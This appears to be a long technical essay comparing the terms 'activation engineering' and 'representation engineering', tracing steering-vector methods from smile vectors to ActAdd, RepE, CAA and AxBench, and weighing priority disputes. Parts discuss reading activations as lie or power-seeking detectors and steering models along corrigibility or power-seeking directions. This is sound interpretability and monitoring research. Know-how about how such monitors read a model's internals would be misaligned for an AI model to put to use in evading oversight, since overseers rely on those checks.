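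"Steering" is too broad a name on its own. Turner and colleagues use "LLM steering" as a heading for every way of influencing a model's output, including prompts and fine-tuning, so the name needs the word "activation" to be specific.

### No place for reading

The name's main weakness is that it leaves out reading activations. Under the May definition, activation engineering means modifying activations to steer a model, so a lie detector that only computes a score doesn't qualify, and neither do the probes Google runs on Gemini. ActAdd records activations, but only to build a vector, which it never uses to measure anything.

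People have used the term more broadly than its definition. LessWrong's page defines activation engineering as "direct manipulation" of activations, yet it also lists a post on how well truth probes generalise, which is about reading activations. Forum users evidently wanted to keep work on reading and manipulation in one place.

One reply is that reading doesn't need a new name because researchers had called it probing for years before 2023. Someone who both probes and steers a model can use both words. This is a good answer for anyone who thinks of probing and steering as separate techniques, but it is less helpful for projects such as the Assistant Axis work by Lu and colleagues, where the system reads a score and uses it to decide when to intervene.

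Turner's group also replied, more ambitiously, that steering can itself reveal what a model represents. A probe may pick up on a coincidence in the data or, as Zou and colleagues later found in their utility experiment, on a direction that hardly affects the model's writing. But if adding a "love" vector makes the model write more lovingly, the direction must affect what the model does. In the maze network, the cheese vector led Turner's group to the part that tracked where the cheese was, and by changing a single activation there they could often send the mouse where they chose.

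This is a strong reason to include steering in interpretability research, but people who want to monitor a model without changing its behaviour still need another word for what they do.

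## The case that both names cover older techniques

Both names date from 2023, but the techniques of reading a direction and adding one are several years older. Alain and Bengio trained linear probes in 2016, and by 2015 researchers working on image generators had subtracted one average vector from another and added the result to new faces. On the strongest version of this view, a method is a procedure for computing something, so it isn't new just because someone renames it, runs it on a different kind of network or picks a different concept. Representation engineering would then be mostly linear probing plus vector arithmetic, and activation engineering would be vector arithmetic alone.

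### Smile vectors

Larsen and colleagues, in *Autoencoding beyond pixels using a learned similarity metric* (2015), used a network that compresses a photo of a face into a list of numbers, the latent vector, and rebuilds the face from it. Arithmetic on word vectors inspired them to look for directions for visual features. For each feature, such as glasses or a fringe, they averaged the latent vectors of all the photos with it and subtracted the average for those without it. Adding the difference to another face's latent vector gave the rebuilt face glasses or a fringe.

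*Deep Feature Consistent Variational Autoencoder* (2016) writes the edit as z + αz_smiling, which has the same form as h + αv. In the resulting images, adding the vector made an unsmiling man smile, and subtracting it removed a woman's smile by changing only the shape of her mouth.

White coined the term "smile vector" in *Sampling Generative Networks* (2016) and also dealt with a problem that came back in 2023. In the celebrity photos that White used, women smiled more often than men, so the average smiling face was also a more feminine one. If a is the share of men among the smiling faces and b their share among the others, the subtraction gives roughly

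measured smile vector = s + (a − b)m

where s is the true smile direction and m points from female faces to male ones. With a = 0.4 and b = 0.6, the result is s − 0.2m, and adding it makes a face slightly less masculine as well as happier. White's remedy was to balance the two groups so that a equals b. Rimsky's sycophancy vector, which may partly be an agreement vector, has the same flaw, and the same remedy would apply if anyone could collect enough sycophantic answers that disagree with the user.

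Unlike a language model, an image autoencoder has a second half trained to turn latent vectors into pictures, so it is not very surprising that it can handle a shifted one. Nobody trains the later layers of GPT-2 to accept edited activations, and Turner's group found it puzzling that they did. Deep feature interpolation, a 2016 technique, is a partial precedent even for this, since it made similar edits using the features of ordinary pretrained image networks.

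### Concept vectors and steering vectors before the names

Reading and adding came close to merging in 2018, when Kim and colleagues introduced concept activation vectors for image classifiers. They trained a linear classifier to separate a network's activations on examples of a concept, such as stripes, from its activations on random images. The concept activation vector v is the direction at right angles to the classifier's boundary. They then measured how quickly the network's score for a class such as "zebra" changes as the activation moves along v:

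sensitivity = (score(h + εv) − score(h)) / ε, for a very small ε

The term h + εv is a steered activation, so this measures the effect of steering very slightly with a vector from a probe. But Kim and colleagues wanted to explain the network's decisions and did not change its output. Zou and colleagues cite the work among earlier efforts to find directions that represent concepts.

Plug and Play Language Models (Dathathri et al., 2020) changed a language model's output by repeatedly adjusting its stored activations while it generated text. The method used a separate classifier for each attribute, such as positive sentiment, and adjusted the activations to raise that classifier's score. Turner and colleagues call this system an "early antecedent" of activation engineering. However, it has no fixed direction, because it computes the adjustment anew for each text.

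The closest precedent is *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models* (2022), by Subramani and colleagues. They froze a small version of GPT-2 with 117 million weights and searched for a vector that would make it produce a chosen sentence x:

z = the vector that maximises Σ log p(x_t | earlier tokens, z)

Subramani and colleagues started from a random vector and improved it by gradient descent so that adding it to a language model's activations would make the model produce a chosen sentence. They tried adding it at several places, including after the attention and feed-forward parts of a layer, and the model reproduced the chosen sentences almost perfectly. They could also change a sentence's sentiment by adding and subtracting these vectors, so by 2022 they were already using vector arithmetic on a language model's activations to control what it wrote.

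The word "steering" was also in use before the name "activation engineering". The image researchers had written of "attribute vectors" and Kim's group of "concept activation vectors", but Subramani's title used "steering vectors" a year before the May 2023 post, and Turner and colleagues cite that paper for the term.

Neel Nanda had also combined reading and adding before the May post, using the model trained on Othello moves. He trained linear probes to read the state of the board, then added or subtracted the probes' directions to change which moves the model predicted as legal.

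Inference-Time Intervention (ITI) appeared after the May post and before the RepE paper, so it is a precedent only for the name "representation engineering". Li and colleagues trained linear probes to find the attention heads whose activations differed between true and false statements. They then added a vector at those heads while the model was answering, which roughly doubled the model's score on TruthfulQA. ITI already uses reading to decide where to intervene, and it targets truthfulness, the subject of the RepE paper's best-known result. Turner and colleagues say Li's group developed ITI independently of them.

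### The comment thread of May 2023

Researchers began arguing about novelty as soon as Turner's group coined "activation engineering". In the comments on the group's post, Thomas Kwa called the work "the most impressive concrete achievement in alignment I've seen". Dan Hendrycks, who five months later was the last author of the RepE paper, commented as "Dan H" and asked for a more thorough related work section, since empirical papers usually discuss ten or more earlier ones.

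Hendrycks had been looking for one paper in particular, *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, and eventually found a sentence about it in a footnote. Task arithmetic applies the smile-vector idea to a model's weights. Researchers fine-tune a model on a task, subtract the old weights from the new ones, and add or subtract the difference:

τ = θ_after − θ_before, and then θ becomes θ + λτ

Here θ stands for all the model's weights and λ sets the strength. For example, subtracting a vector obtained by training on toxic text makes a model less toxic.

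Oliver Habryka, a moderator of the forum, replied that he had counted about ten related works and that the bar looked arbitrary anyway. Hendrycks had misread an odd formatting break and thought the section ended after two papers. He accepted the correction but kept to his main point. He argued that a good related-work section lets busy readers see how new something is. He had seen quite a few papers steer models with this kind of arithmetic in the past year, he said, while many of the forum's readers probably hadn't. He asked what Kwa's praise implied about the forum's ability to notice progress made elsewhere if outsiders had already published a similar idea.

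Another commenter answered that a steering vector needs only a tiny amount of data and no training, while a task vector requires fine-tuning on a lot of data. Hendrycks agreed that steering vectors were more efficient and asked whether they performed worse. Habryka pointed out that Hendrycks's own papers often gave each related work only half a sentence. Hendrycks replied that he usually worked in areas with few similar papers, and that he had compared his work with close rivals at length where they existed.

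The user jsteinhardt then sided with Hendrycks. Jsteinhardt couldn't tell whether the post was "basically the same" as the task arithmetic paper but assumed that it was, and complained that a moderator was nitpicking the only person to raise the issue. Jsteinhardt added that people with the expertise to make such points had mostly given up commenting on the forum.

Turner replied that task arithmetic and activation addition were very different, because task arithmetic requires fine-tuning and changes the weights, while activation addition leaves the weights unchanged and changes nothing that lasts beyond the run. He noted that the appendix cited 14 papers, some of which had been in footnotes so that readers would reach the results sooner. He didn't consider Habryka's correction a nitpick, and he moved the footnoted citations into the main text of the appendix and added a paragraph on task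 arithmetic.

Turner was right that adding a steering vector differs from changing the weights. If a layer multiplies its input x by a matrix W, changing W by ΔW changes the output by ΔW·x, which depends on the input. A steering vector adds the same αv whatever the input is. The two are equivalent only when the weight change is confined to a bias.

In a longer comment, jsteinhardt praised the write-up as more thorough than almost anything else on the forum and conceded that Hendrycks had focused too much on one paper. The comment named activation vectors in computer vision as the closest precedents, followed by work on controlling generated text and on editing activations along the directions of probes. It described all of these as variations on one idea. People can learn a direction or get it by averaging, then apply it to weights or activations, for images or text, and in jsteinhardt's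 view what works in one case usually works in the others. The comment concluded that Turner's group had adapted "well-explored ideas" to a use they cared about, and that calling activation additions "a new way of interacting with LLMs" was misleading. Turner thanked jsteinhardt and expected the comment to improve the paper.

One of the steps in that argument is that averaging is "more or less the same as one step of gradient descent". For a linear probe, this can be exact. Take a logistic-regression probe that starts at zero and has equal numbers of positive and negative examples. It gives every example a probability of one half, so its first step is in the direction

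¼ × (average positive activation − average negative activation)

If the averages are (4, 5) for honest activations and (1, 1) for dishonest ones, the probe's first training step is along (0.75, 1), the same direction as the difference between the averages, (3, 4). But people train probes for more than one step. Further training turns the vector towards whatever separates the two groups best, so it can end up behaving very differently from the difference between the averages. In the utility experiment, the fully trained probe had little or no effect on the model's writing.

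The history in the comment is harder to dispute. In the May post, the group acknowledged that others had already steered language models by adding vectors, and claimed only to be the first to do so without using optimisation to find the vectors. Hendrycks's question about performance went unanswered for longer. Turner and colleagues chose not to compare ActAdd with fine-tuning because they wanted to consider lighter interventions, and Turner published such a comparison only for contrastive activation addition.

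### Greenblatt on linear probes

The RepE paper met a similar objection in early 2024. After the blogger Scott Alexander described it enthusiastically in a post on honest AI, Ryan Greenblatt replied with *On Scott Alexander’s description of Representation Engineering*. Greenblatt argued that Alexander should have compared the paper's method with a linear probe, an extremely well-known technique, rather than with hunting for individual neurons that signal lying. Greenblatt thought the method looked impressive next to the search for neurons, but that the paper didn't show it adds much to a linear probe.

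The evidence comes from the paper's own utility experiment, in which logistic regression was the best reading method. Greenblatt expected ordinary probes to do about as well at detecting lies, perhaps with more training data, but warned that this single experiment is weak evidence about which method is best in general.

Greenblatt was also understandably confused about what the experiment compared. Zou and colleagues let researchers use any linear model in the last step of LAT, including a supervised probe, and they describe all the methods in the experiment as variants of LAT. By that definition a linear probe is a kind of LAT, so it can't outperform LAT. This is the best evidence for the sceptical view of the name, because here it covers a technique that already had a name.

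Hendrycks had answered a similar objection by pointing out that the paper's directions can also change the model's behaviour. Greenblatt accepted that ordinary probes are probably worse at this, but doubted that it matters to someone who only wants a detector. For control, Greenblatt thought the method should be compared with fine-tuning on examples of good behaviour, and didn't think the paper had done this. Subtracting one average from another also gives a direction that works for both detection and control, and Greenblatt considered this equivalent to ActAdd.

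Another criticism is that label-free methods still need a dataset in which mainly the intended concept varies, and building one takes almost as much work as labelling. An honesty vector might also track whether the text already contains a lie. Adding it to the model's activations would then change the model's representation of the conversation so far, much as a prompt full of lies would, and reading it wouldn't reveal that the model is about to lie.

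Greenblatt still credited the paper with giving a clear framework for using simple classifiers to detect things like power-seeking, combining detection and control in one method, and explaining how each can check the other. It also showed in more cases than earlier work that labels aren't always necessary. Greenblatt thought the method probably needed less data than earlier ways of controlling models, and that the top-down framing might be an improvement. Most of this credits the paper with organising and extending known techniques, which is close to what its abstract claims.

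*AxBench* (2025) introduced a benchmark that tests LAT, steering vectors and linear probes on the same tasks, because no existing benchmark compared them directly. Prompting beat all of them at steering.

### What was new in 2023

The newer methods may be novel in finding vectors without optimisation. *ActAdd Steering Language Models Without Optimization*, the forum post announcing the full paper, calls the method unusual because it needs no gradient descent and no training data beyond the contrast pair. The newer methods may also be novel in how few examples they need.

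| Method | Year | Examples for one vector | Gradient descent or probe training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smile vector | 2016 | A labelled photo dataset | No |
| Subramani's steering vector | 2022 | 1 sentence | Yes |
| ActAdd | 2023 | 2 prompts | No |
| ITI | 2023 | Dozens | Yes |
| LAT with PCA | 2023 | 5 to 128 usually suffice | No |

Two methods from before 2023 each had one of the two features that ActAdd and LAT combine. White's avoided optimisation, and Subramani's needed only one sentence, although the resulting vector did no more than reproduce that sentence. Having both features made it practical to try many ideas in an afternoon.

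A successful experiment also shows something different when the vector is found without optimisation. Gradient descent can search 768 dimensions for any vector that produces the desired text, so its success shows mainly that such a vector exists. The difference between "Love" and "Hate" was never adjusted to make the model loving, so if adding it works, the model must already have been representing something like that contrast as a direction. I think this is the best reply to the claim that averaging and learning are interchangeable.

 

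The models were also much larger. Subramani's had 117 million weights, GPT-2-XL has about 13 times that number, and the largest LLaMA-2 model in the RepE paper has about 600 times that number. Size alone doesn't make a method new, but chat training made a new kind of contrast possible. The RepE paper's opposed honest and dishonest prompts only work with a model that follows instructions, so Zou and colleagues used chat models to study functions such as lying. A smile vector requires photos that somebody has already sorted, but a chat model can produce both sides of the contrast on request.

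Some of the concepts in the RepE paper had been studied before. Zou and colleagues cite work from 2019 that found a dimension for commonsense morality in text embeddings, and a 2022 paper in which Burns and colleagues found representations of truthfulness in language models without using labels. The RepE paper covered a wider range, applying one set of tools to honesty, power-seeking, emotion, harmlessness, bias and memorisation. It also introduced LoRRA, which trains a model's weights towards an internal target. None of the precedents from Larsen to ITI does this. The claim that neither name brought a new method is therefore nearly right about reading and adding directions, but too strong for LoRRA.

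## Whether the two names describe different procedures

Researchers add a vector in the same way whichever name they use, so any difference in procedure must be in how they compute it. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) says the methods differ mainly in how many contrast examples they use, where in the model they read the activations, and whether they then apply a further linear transformation. A researcher could make any of these practical choices without holding a view about neuroscience or circuits.

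### Three rules for extracting a vector

Let d = h⁺ − h⁻ be the difference between the two activations in a contrast pair, with the pairs numbered from 1 to N.

| Method | Rule | Length of v |
|---|---|---|
| ActAdd | v = d₁ | Same as d₁ |
| CAA | v = (d₁ + d₂ + … + d_N) / N | Same as the average |
| LAT | v = the unit vector u along which the d's vary most | Always 1 |

With a single pair of contrasting prompts, CAA's rule reduces to ActAdd's. The remaining difference is that ActAdd keeps a separate vector for each token position, while CAA uses one vector for all of them.

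Both subtraction rules also appear in the RepE paper. Zou and colleagues compared five methods in their utility experiment. One subtracts the activation for "Hate" from the activation for "Love", the same words Turner's group had used, and another takes the difference between two averages. Their contrast vector is also the difference between the activations for one pair of prompts, recomputed for each input.

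That leaves principal component analysis (PCA) as the only rule in the table that might separate the two names.

### The mean and the principal component

Suppose three contrast pairs give the differences (3, 1), (3, −1) and (3, 0). The first number reflects the concept, and the second reflects incidental wording. Their mean is (3, 0), which points along (1, 0).

Standard PCA first centres the vectors by subtracting their average from each one, which leaves (0, 1), (0, −1) and (0, 0). All the remaining variation is along the second axis, so PCA returns (0, 1). This direction represents the wording and is at right angles to the mean, which represents the concept.

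Without centring, PCA finds the direction with the largest sum of squared scores. The sum is 9 + 9 + 9 = 27 along (1, 0) and 1 + 1 + 0 = 2 along (0, 1), so PCA returns (1, 0), the same direction as the mean.

One identity covers all three results. For any unit vector u, with m as the mean of the differences,

average of (u·d)² = (u·m)² + variance of u·d

The mean points in the direction that maximises the first term on the right. Centred PCA maximises the second term, and uncentred PCA maximises their sum. Uncentred PCA therefore agrees with the mean when the differences vary little relative to their mean, but it can return a different direction when they vary more. If the differences were (3, 5), (3, −5) and (3, 0), the average square would be 9 along the first axis and about 16.7 along the second, so even uncentred PCA would return (0, 1), although the mean points along (1, 0).

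### Centring and signs in practice

In Appendix C.1 of the RepE paper, Zou and colleagues normalise each difference before fitting PCA, but they don't mention centring. The panda-guard module `panda_guard.role.defenses.repe_utils.rep_readers`, a third-party adaptation of their code, centres the vectors before running PCA.

Centring does little harm if the average is already close to zero, as it usually is in LAT. For functions, Zou and colleagues flip the sign of every second difference, and for concepts they pair texts without looking at the labels. Flipping a sign doesn't change (u·d)², so the left side of the identity stays the same while m shrinks. Centring then removes little, so LAT comes close to uncentred PCA.

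In the example, flipping the second difference gives (3, 1), (−3, 1) and (3, 0). Centred PCA now returns roughly (1, −0.09), about five degrees away from (1, 0). With hundreds of pairs instead of three, the error would normally be much smaller.

Normalising also gives every pair the same weight in LAT, whereas in CAA a pair whose difference is ten times as long counts ten times as much towards the average.

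Other developers have dealt with centring in similar ways. *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025) multiplies each difference by +1 or −1 at random before PCA. The software framework *EasySteer* (2025) has an option that subtracts each pair's midpoint from both of its activations. If d is the difference between the two activations, this leaves d/2 and −d/2, which average to exactly zero.

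Without such a step, the failure in the example can happen on real models. In *Two bugs in repeng*, a post about an open-source steering library, bamdad describes pairing one fixed prompt, "Tell me about oceans.", with prompts about a list of other words. The library's PCA method returned a direction that had almost nothing to do with oceans. At every layer, it was identical to the main axis of variation among the other prompts. PCA vectors from two halves of the data had a similarity of only about 0.1–0.4, compared with 0.98 for the difference between means. bamdad reports this problem only for contrasts with one fixed side and makes no claim about the library's normal use.

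The maintainers of IBM's *Activation Steering* (2024), another library with a related problem, fixed a bug in "PCA_centering" in July 2025. A month later they made "pairwise" PCA the default because it reproduced the results in their paper more closely.

### AxBench

*AxBench* (January 2025) tests detection and steering separately, on 500 concepts and two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 model. For each concept, a language model wrote 72 responses that included it, and 72 ordinary responses from the Gemma model served as negative examples. The detection score is the probability that a method ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing would score 0.5. For steering, another language model gave each response three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The overall score is their harmonic mean, which is zero if any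 rating is zero.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| LAT | 0.712 | 0.127 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |

The difference between means beat LAT at both tasks. But it used the labels and LAT did not, and the LAT in this test was a weak version. The AxBench team paired activations at random from the whole training set, so about half the pairs would have had two positives or two negatives, and the differences within those pairs would reflect whatever else the texts were about. Zou and colleagues had found that PCA can work better when the two texts in a pair are alike except for the concept. The AxBench team also found no significant change when they ran LAT on the positive examples alone. That version has no contrast between positive and negative examples, so LAT with random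 pairs was probably picking up general variation between texts. The scores are a reason to be wary of random pairing, but they are little evidence about how LAT performs with well-matched pairs.

The linear probe detected concepts as well as the difference between means did, but its steering score was less than half as high. This fits the earlier example of Fisher's discriminant, which detected concepts better than the difference between means but was less suited to steering. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) gives the general formula for Fisher's direction, which is the difference between means multiplied by the inverse of a matrix that records the spread within each group.

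The AxBench team introduced ReFT-r1, which trains one vector both to detect a concept and to steer towards it. It was among the best detectors and steered far better than any other single vector. Optimisation alone doesn't explain this, because a vector trained only to make the model produce the positive examples scored just 0.026 at steering. These results lend some support to Zou and colleagues' view that researchers should study reading and control together, although ReFT-r1 is not one of their methods.

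### Comparisons on matched pairs

*A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (Im and Li, 2025) came closer to a like-for-like test. Im and Li used multiple-choice questions on seven behaviours, including refusal and wealth-seeking, and built every vector from pairs that differ only in the answer. They then added all the vectors at the same layer of a 7B Llama chat model and used separate questions to choose the best strength for each. Their accuracy figures, averaged here over the seven behaviours, measure how often the model chose the answer showing the behaviour.

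| Rule | Steering towards the behaviour | Steering away from it |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of differences | 75% | 18% |
| PCA of differences | 53% | 41% |
| Linear classifier | 57% | 28% |

The mean clearly performed best in both directions. Im and Li label the PCA row "RepE", but their formula has no sign flip, and every difference runs from the negative answer to the positive one. They point out that the first principal component would be undefined if all the differences were equal, but flipping signs prevents this failure. In their plot of the activations for corrigibility, the positive and negative groups differed along a line almost at right angles to the PCA vector, as in the three-vector example. The low scores therefore probably come from centring, and LAT as Zou and colleagues specified it for functions might have done much better.

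Im and Li also prove that the mean is the best possible steering vector in one sense. It minimises the average squared distance between the steered negative activation and its positive partner:

average of ‖h⁺ − (h⁻ + v)‖²

For the three differences above, the squared distances add up to 29 with no vector and to 2 with v = (3, 0). Adding any nonzero multiple of (0, 1) raises the total above 29, so by this measure the centred PCA vector is worse than no vector. The proof is correct, but it doesn't cover the model's later layers, and the vector that brings activations closest to the positive ones may not be the one that changes behaviour most.

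In other tests, the model wrote free text and GPT-4 rated it on a scale from 1 to 10. The mean had the largest effect on four behaviours, the classifier on the other three, and PCA on none. On corrigibility, the classifier moved the rating by 7.58 points and the mean by 2.28. On questions where the model already preferred the desired answer, the mean lowered that answer's probability by 7 to 53 percentage points, whereas the classifier raised it slightly. A vector long enough to move a negative activation into the positive group may push an activation already in that group past it.

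*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) examines when steering with the mean works. Across 36 datasets, it compares how far apart the positive and negative activations are with how reliably the vector steers. Greater separation along either the steering vector or a trained classifier's direction predicted more reliable steering. Reading activations can therefore help researchers judge a steering vector before they use it, even if they read along a different direction.

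*Selective Steering* (2026) calls the difference between means the most established way to construct a steering vector. However, the software doesn't tie that method or PCA to either name. By changing a setting, users can replace the default mean with PCA in the steering-vectors library (*Advanced usage*), or replace PCA with a difference between means in panda-guard's version of the RepE code.

### Where the activations come from

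The choice of text and token can matter as much as the formula. In *Where Steering Signals Come From*, Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) kept the adding step the same and varied only the activations used to build the vector. They tested three chat models on 20 targets, such as mentioning cats, sounding angry or refusing requests, and counted a response as a success if it showed the target and was still readable. They averaged the success rates across the models and several rules for building the vector, including the mean and PCA.

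| Text the model reads | Activation at the last token | Average over all tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction and question | 47.6% | 33.3% |
| Instruction, question and answer | 24.8% | 42.6% |
| Answer only | 21.6% | 19.8% |

The best vectors came from the moment just before the model would start to answer. Answers that already showed the behaviour were a poor source on their own. Ye and colleagues conclude that steering depends more on what the model is about to do than on what is already in the text.

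Their result doesn't favour LAT over CAA, because neither name's definition specifies where to read the activations. LAT's prompts for concepts break off just before the model would state the amount, while CAA reads the activation at an answer letter that is already there. But LAT itself uses every token of the response when the target is a function, and a researcher could average differences, as CAA does, using activations recorded at LAT's position.

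Reading also depends on which token the activations come from. In one of Zou and colleagues' tests, a misleading hint in the prompt reduced a 7B model's accuracy at judging which of two scenarios was happier. Accuracy fell from 79.2% to 67.8% with activations from the last token, but only from 76.5% to 74.6% with activations from the word "happiness".

### What falls outside the overlap

Methods differ in whether they use a mean or a principal component and in which token they use, but researchers using either name can choose any of these options. The names differ more clearly in which other practices they cover. The table uses the May 2023 definition of activation engineering and the October 2023 definition of RepE.

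| Practice | Activation engineering | Representation engineering |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a vector from contrasting prompts | Yes | Yes |
| Scoring activations without changing them | No | Yes |
| Training weights towards a target activation | No | Yes |
| Adding a vector found by optimisation | Yes | Yes, but not through LAT |
| Adding a direction from a sparse autoencoder | Yes | Yes, but not through LAT |
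| Switching off one attention head | Yes | Doubtful |

Zou and colleagues describe the difference in much the same way. In their introduction, they associate activation engineering with applying vectors to frozen models, and say they want to learn from both reading and control experiments and to introduce methods for tuning representations. They are comparing scope, and don't mention a different way of computing a vector.

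Even reading overlaps with steering once researchers want to know whether a direction matters to the model. Zou and colleagues list four kinds of experiment for evaluating a direction:

- **Correlation:** check whether scores along the direction predict the concept.
- **Manipulation:** strengthen or suppress the activity and see whether behaviour changes.
- **Termination:** remove the activity and measure what the model can no longer do.
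- **Recovery:** remove the concept completely, put the activity back, and see whether performance returns.

Of the four kinds of experiment, all except correlation change the activations, so they involve activation engineering even when their purpose is to check a reading.

Some steering vectors don't come from contrast pairs. Subramani's group found theirs by gradient descent, for example. Others come from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite each activation as a combination of a few directions from a very large set. People or language models then label the directions by looking at the texts that activate them. A sparse autoencoder uses different vectors for the two operations:

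score = f(w_in·h + b), and h becomes h + αw_out

Here b is a learned constant and f sets weak scores to zero. On *AxBench*, directions from sparse autoencoders scored 0.695 for detection and 0.165 for steering. Using labelled examples to pick the direction that best detected each concept raised the detection score to 0.917 but lowered the steering score to 0.157.

"Steering" describes these methods well because someone still adds a vector while the model is running. They also fit Zou and colleagues' definition of representation control, which doesn't limit where the vector comes from. Switching off an attention head is harder to classify. Turner's group gave it as an example of activation engineering, but RepE is supposed to centre its analysis on representations rather than individual components.

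LoRRA is the clearest case in which the two names refer to different procedures for changing a model. In the honesty experiments, its training target was the activation that adding a contrast vector would have produced, which is the same calculation as in ordinary steering. LoRRA then trains adapter weights so that the model produces that activation without the vector being added. As with task arithmetic, the effect of the changed weights depends on the input, so in general it can't be reduced to adding one fixed vector.

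## Who published first and how each side credited the other

Turner's group and Zou's group added vectors to activations in the same way. Turner's group published 142 days earlier if a forum post counts as publication, and 43 days earlier if only a paper does. Whether a later group copied an earlier one depends on what it had seen and how openly it gave credit, so the dates alone don't show copying.

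### The order of events

The LessWrong post that coined "activation engineering" is dated 13 May 2023 and drew 97 comments. The group behind it later announced there that it had written the work up as a full paper and added a few systematic tests. It put the paper on arXiv, where researchers share papers that usually have not been peer reviewed yet.

| Date | What appeared | Where |
|---|---|---|
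| 14 December 2022 | A post on extracting causal directions from activations | Forum |
| 13 May 2023 | The post that coined "activation engineering" | Forum |
| June 2023 | Inference-Time Intervention (ITI) | arXiv |
| 28 July 2023 | Rimsky's first post on activation steering | Forum |
| 20 August 2023 | The ActAdd paper | arXiv |
| 2 October 2023 | The RepE paper | arXiv |
| December 2023 | The paper on contrastive activation addition (CAA) | arXiv |
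| 10 October 2024 | Version 5 of the ActAdd paper | arXiv |

LessWrong lists the December 2022 post under activation engineering, although the post is five months older than the name. So Turner's group was not the first to work on directions of this kind, even on the forum. The name was well established there before "representation engineering" appeared. David Udell, one of Turner's co-authors, had edited the forum's page on activation engineering by 29 August 2023, about five weeks before the RepE paper.

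### What counts as publication

In the comments on the May post, Hendrycks dated work by when it appeared on arXiv. This rule is sensible because arXiv keeps every version of a paper with its date, so anyone can check what the authors wrote and when, while an author can edit a forum post without readers noticing. Researchers who don't follow the forum are also more likely to find a paper.

The rule makes most sense for protecting people who couldn't have known about earlier work. It protects Hendrycks less, because he had discussed the May post in its comments months before his group's paper came out. The ActAdd paper also reached arXiv before the RepE paper, so the rule doesn't change which group came first.

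For one technique, who published first depends on whether forum posts count. Rimsky described averaging over thousands of contrast pairs in a forum post in July 2023, 66 days before the RepE paper, in which Zou and colleagues tested the difference between two averages. Rimsky's own paper didn't reach arXiv until December, so Zou's group was first by arXiv date. Neither group invented the calculation, which researchers had used on pictures of faces in 2015.

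Conference dates are less useful for comparing the two groups because the ActAdd and RepE papers both circulated as preprints. An early version of the ActAdd paper has a 2024 copyright line from AAAI, a large AI conference, but the line is part of the submission template and doesn't show that AAAI accepted the paper.

The papers that built on these two did appear at conferences. Rimsky and colleagues presented CAA at ACL, the main computational linguistics conference, in August 2024. Zou's circuit-breaker paper followed at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, in December 2024. Judged by conference publication, other researchers were ahead of both groups. Subramani's paper on steering vectors appeared in an ACL collection in 2022, and ITI appeared at NeurIPS in 2023.

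Turner's group revised its paper in 2024, so some later papers cite it as "Turner et al., 2024" and the RepE paper as 2023. Readers who go by those years would wrongly conclude that the RepE paper came first.

### How Turner's group revised its paper

In an early version of the ActAdd paper, Turner and colleagues credited Subramani's group, along with Hernandez, Li and Andreas, with pioneering activation engineering. They said their own work went further by letting people specify a vector with ordinary prompts.

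They also included a table that sorted earlier methods by how researchers obtained the vector and whether they applied it to weights or activations. The table included task arithmetic and ITI, but ActAdd was the only method in the row for differences between prompt pairs. The reference list didn't include the RepE paper.

By version 4, the authors were writing "Activation (or representation) engineering", as if the names were interchangeable. They stopped doing this in version 5, which they posted about a year after the RepE paper.

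| | Earlier wording | Version 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Title | *Activation Addition: Steering Language Models Without Optimization* | *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering* |
| Abstract | The authors "investigate activation engineering" | They "introduce activation engineering" |
| Relation to RepE | "Activation (or representation) engineering" in version 4 | RepE "also followed our work" |

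The new title moved the emphasis from one method to the whole practice. Dropping "or representation" was reasonable because representation engineering is the broader term.

The new verb in the abstract is harder to defend. Turner's group did introduce the name, in May 2023, but the early version had credited two other groups with pioneering the practice, and later publications could not change who came first. Readers who see only the newer abstract could easily conclude that steering a model through its activations began with this paper. The Center for AI Safety's publicity had a similar flaw when it called RepE a new approach. In both cases, the authors' detailed account of earlier work was more modest than the short summary.

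RepE came after ActAdd, so the statement that it "also followed our work" is correct about the order. "Followed" could also mean that RepE built on ActAdd.

### How Zou's group revised its paper

Zou and colleagues credited Turner's group early on, citing both Turner's forum posts and the ActAdd paper in the related-work section of version 2 of the RepE paper. Under Hendrycks's rule, they could have cited the ActAdd paper alone, so in practice they treated the posts as work that deserved credit.

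After version 2, the RepE paper added a sentence to its introduction that places work applying vectors to frozen models under "the umbrella of activation engineering" and contrasts it with the aims of RepE. This made the other group's name more prominent, because the introduction is where authors explain what their paper adds. The RepE paper also later cited Rimsky's CAA paper, which didn't exist when RepE first appeared.

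Zou's group did not ignore activation engineering. But version 2 can fairly be criticized for proposing a name for a field without telling readers in the introduction that part of the field already had one. The group fixed this in the later version.

In their revisions, Zou's group explained more fully how its work related to activation engineering, while Turner's group stopped treating the names as equivalent and emphasised that its own work came first.

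### What Turner meant by "follow-on"

Alex Turner had already commented on the order of publication in January 2024, when he referred to "the follow-on representation engineering paper" in the post on CAA. He said the paper had found interesting steering vectors, including one for memorisation, and so described RepE entirely in the vocabulary of activation engineering.

By "follow-on", Turner seems to have meant that the RepE paper built on his group's work, not just that it came later. He wrote that Li's group had independently derived almost the same technique as activation addition, and he said the same of *In-context Vectors*, a paper on reducing toxic language and changing the style of a text. *In-context Vectors* came out in November 2023, after RepE, so "follow-on" would have applied to it as well if the term had meant only "later".

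This is partly right, since Zou and colleagues presented their control methods as improvements on earlier work, including activation addition, but it fits LAT and LoRRA less well.

Turner joked that there must be "something in the water", since three groups had independently arrived at much the same technique within a year. Independent discovery also makes priority less important, and it means that similarity between two papers is weak evidence that one came from the other. Zou's group couldn't claim to have been unaware of Turner's work, but it might well have reached similar methods without it.

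Turner also claimed that his group was the first to control a language model along the directions in the CAA paper, which included sycophancy, corrigibility and power-seeking. Two months before that paper, Zou and colleagues had reported making models less power-seeking in text adventure games. They did this by training adapters, whereas Turner's group added a vector. His claim is therefore defensible if it concerns only adding vectors, but not if it covers every method that uses a model's internal representations to reduce power-seeking.

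### Whether Zou's group copied

Neither "follow-on" nor "followed our work" is an accusation of copying, but readers could check such an accusation against the dates and revisions.

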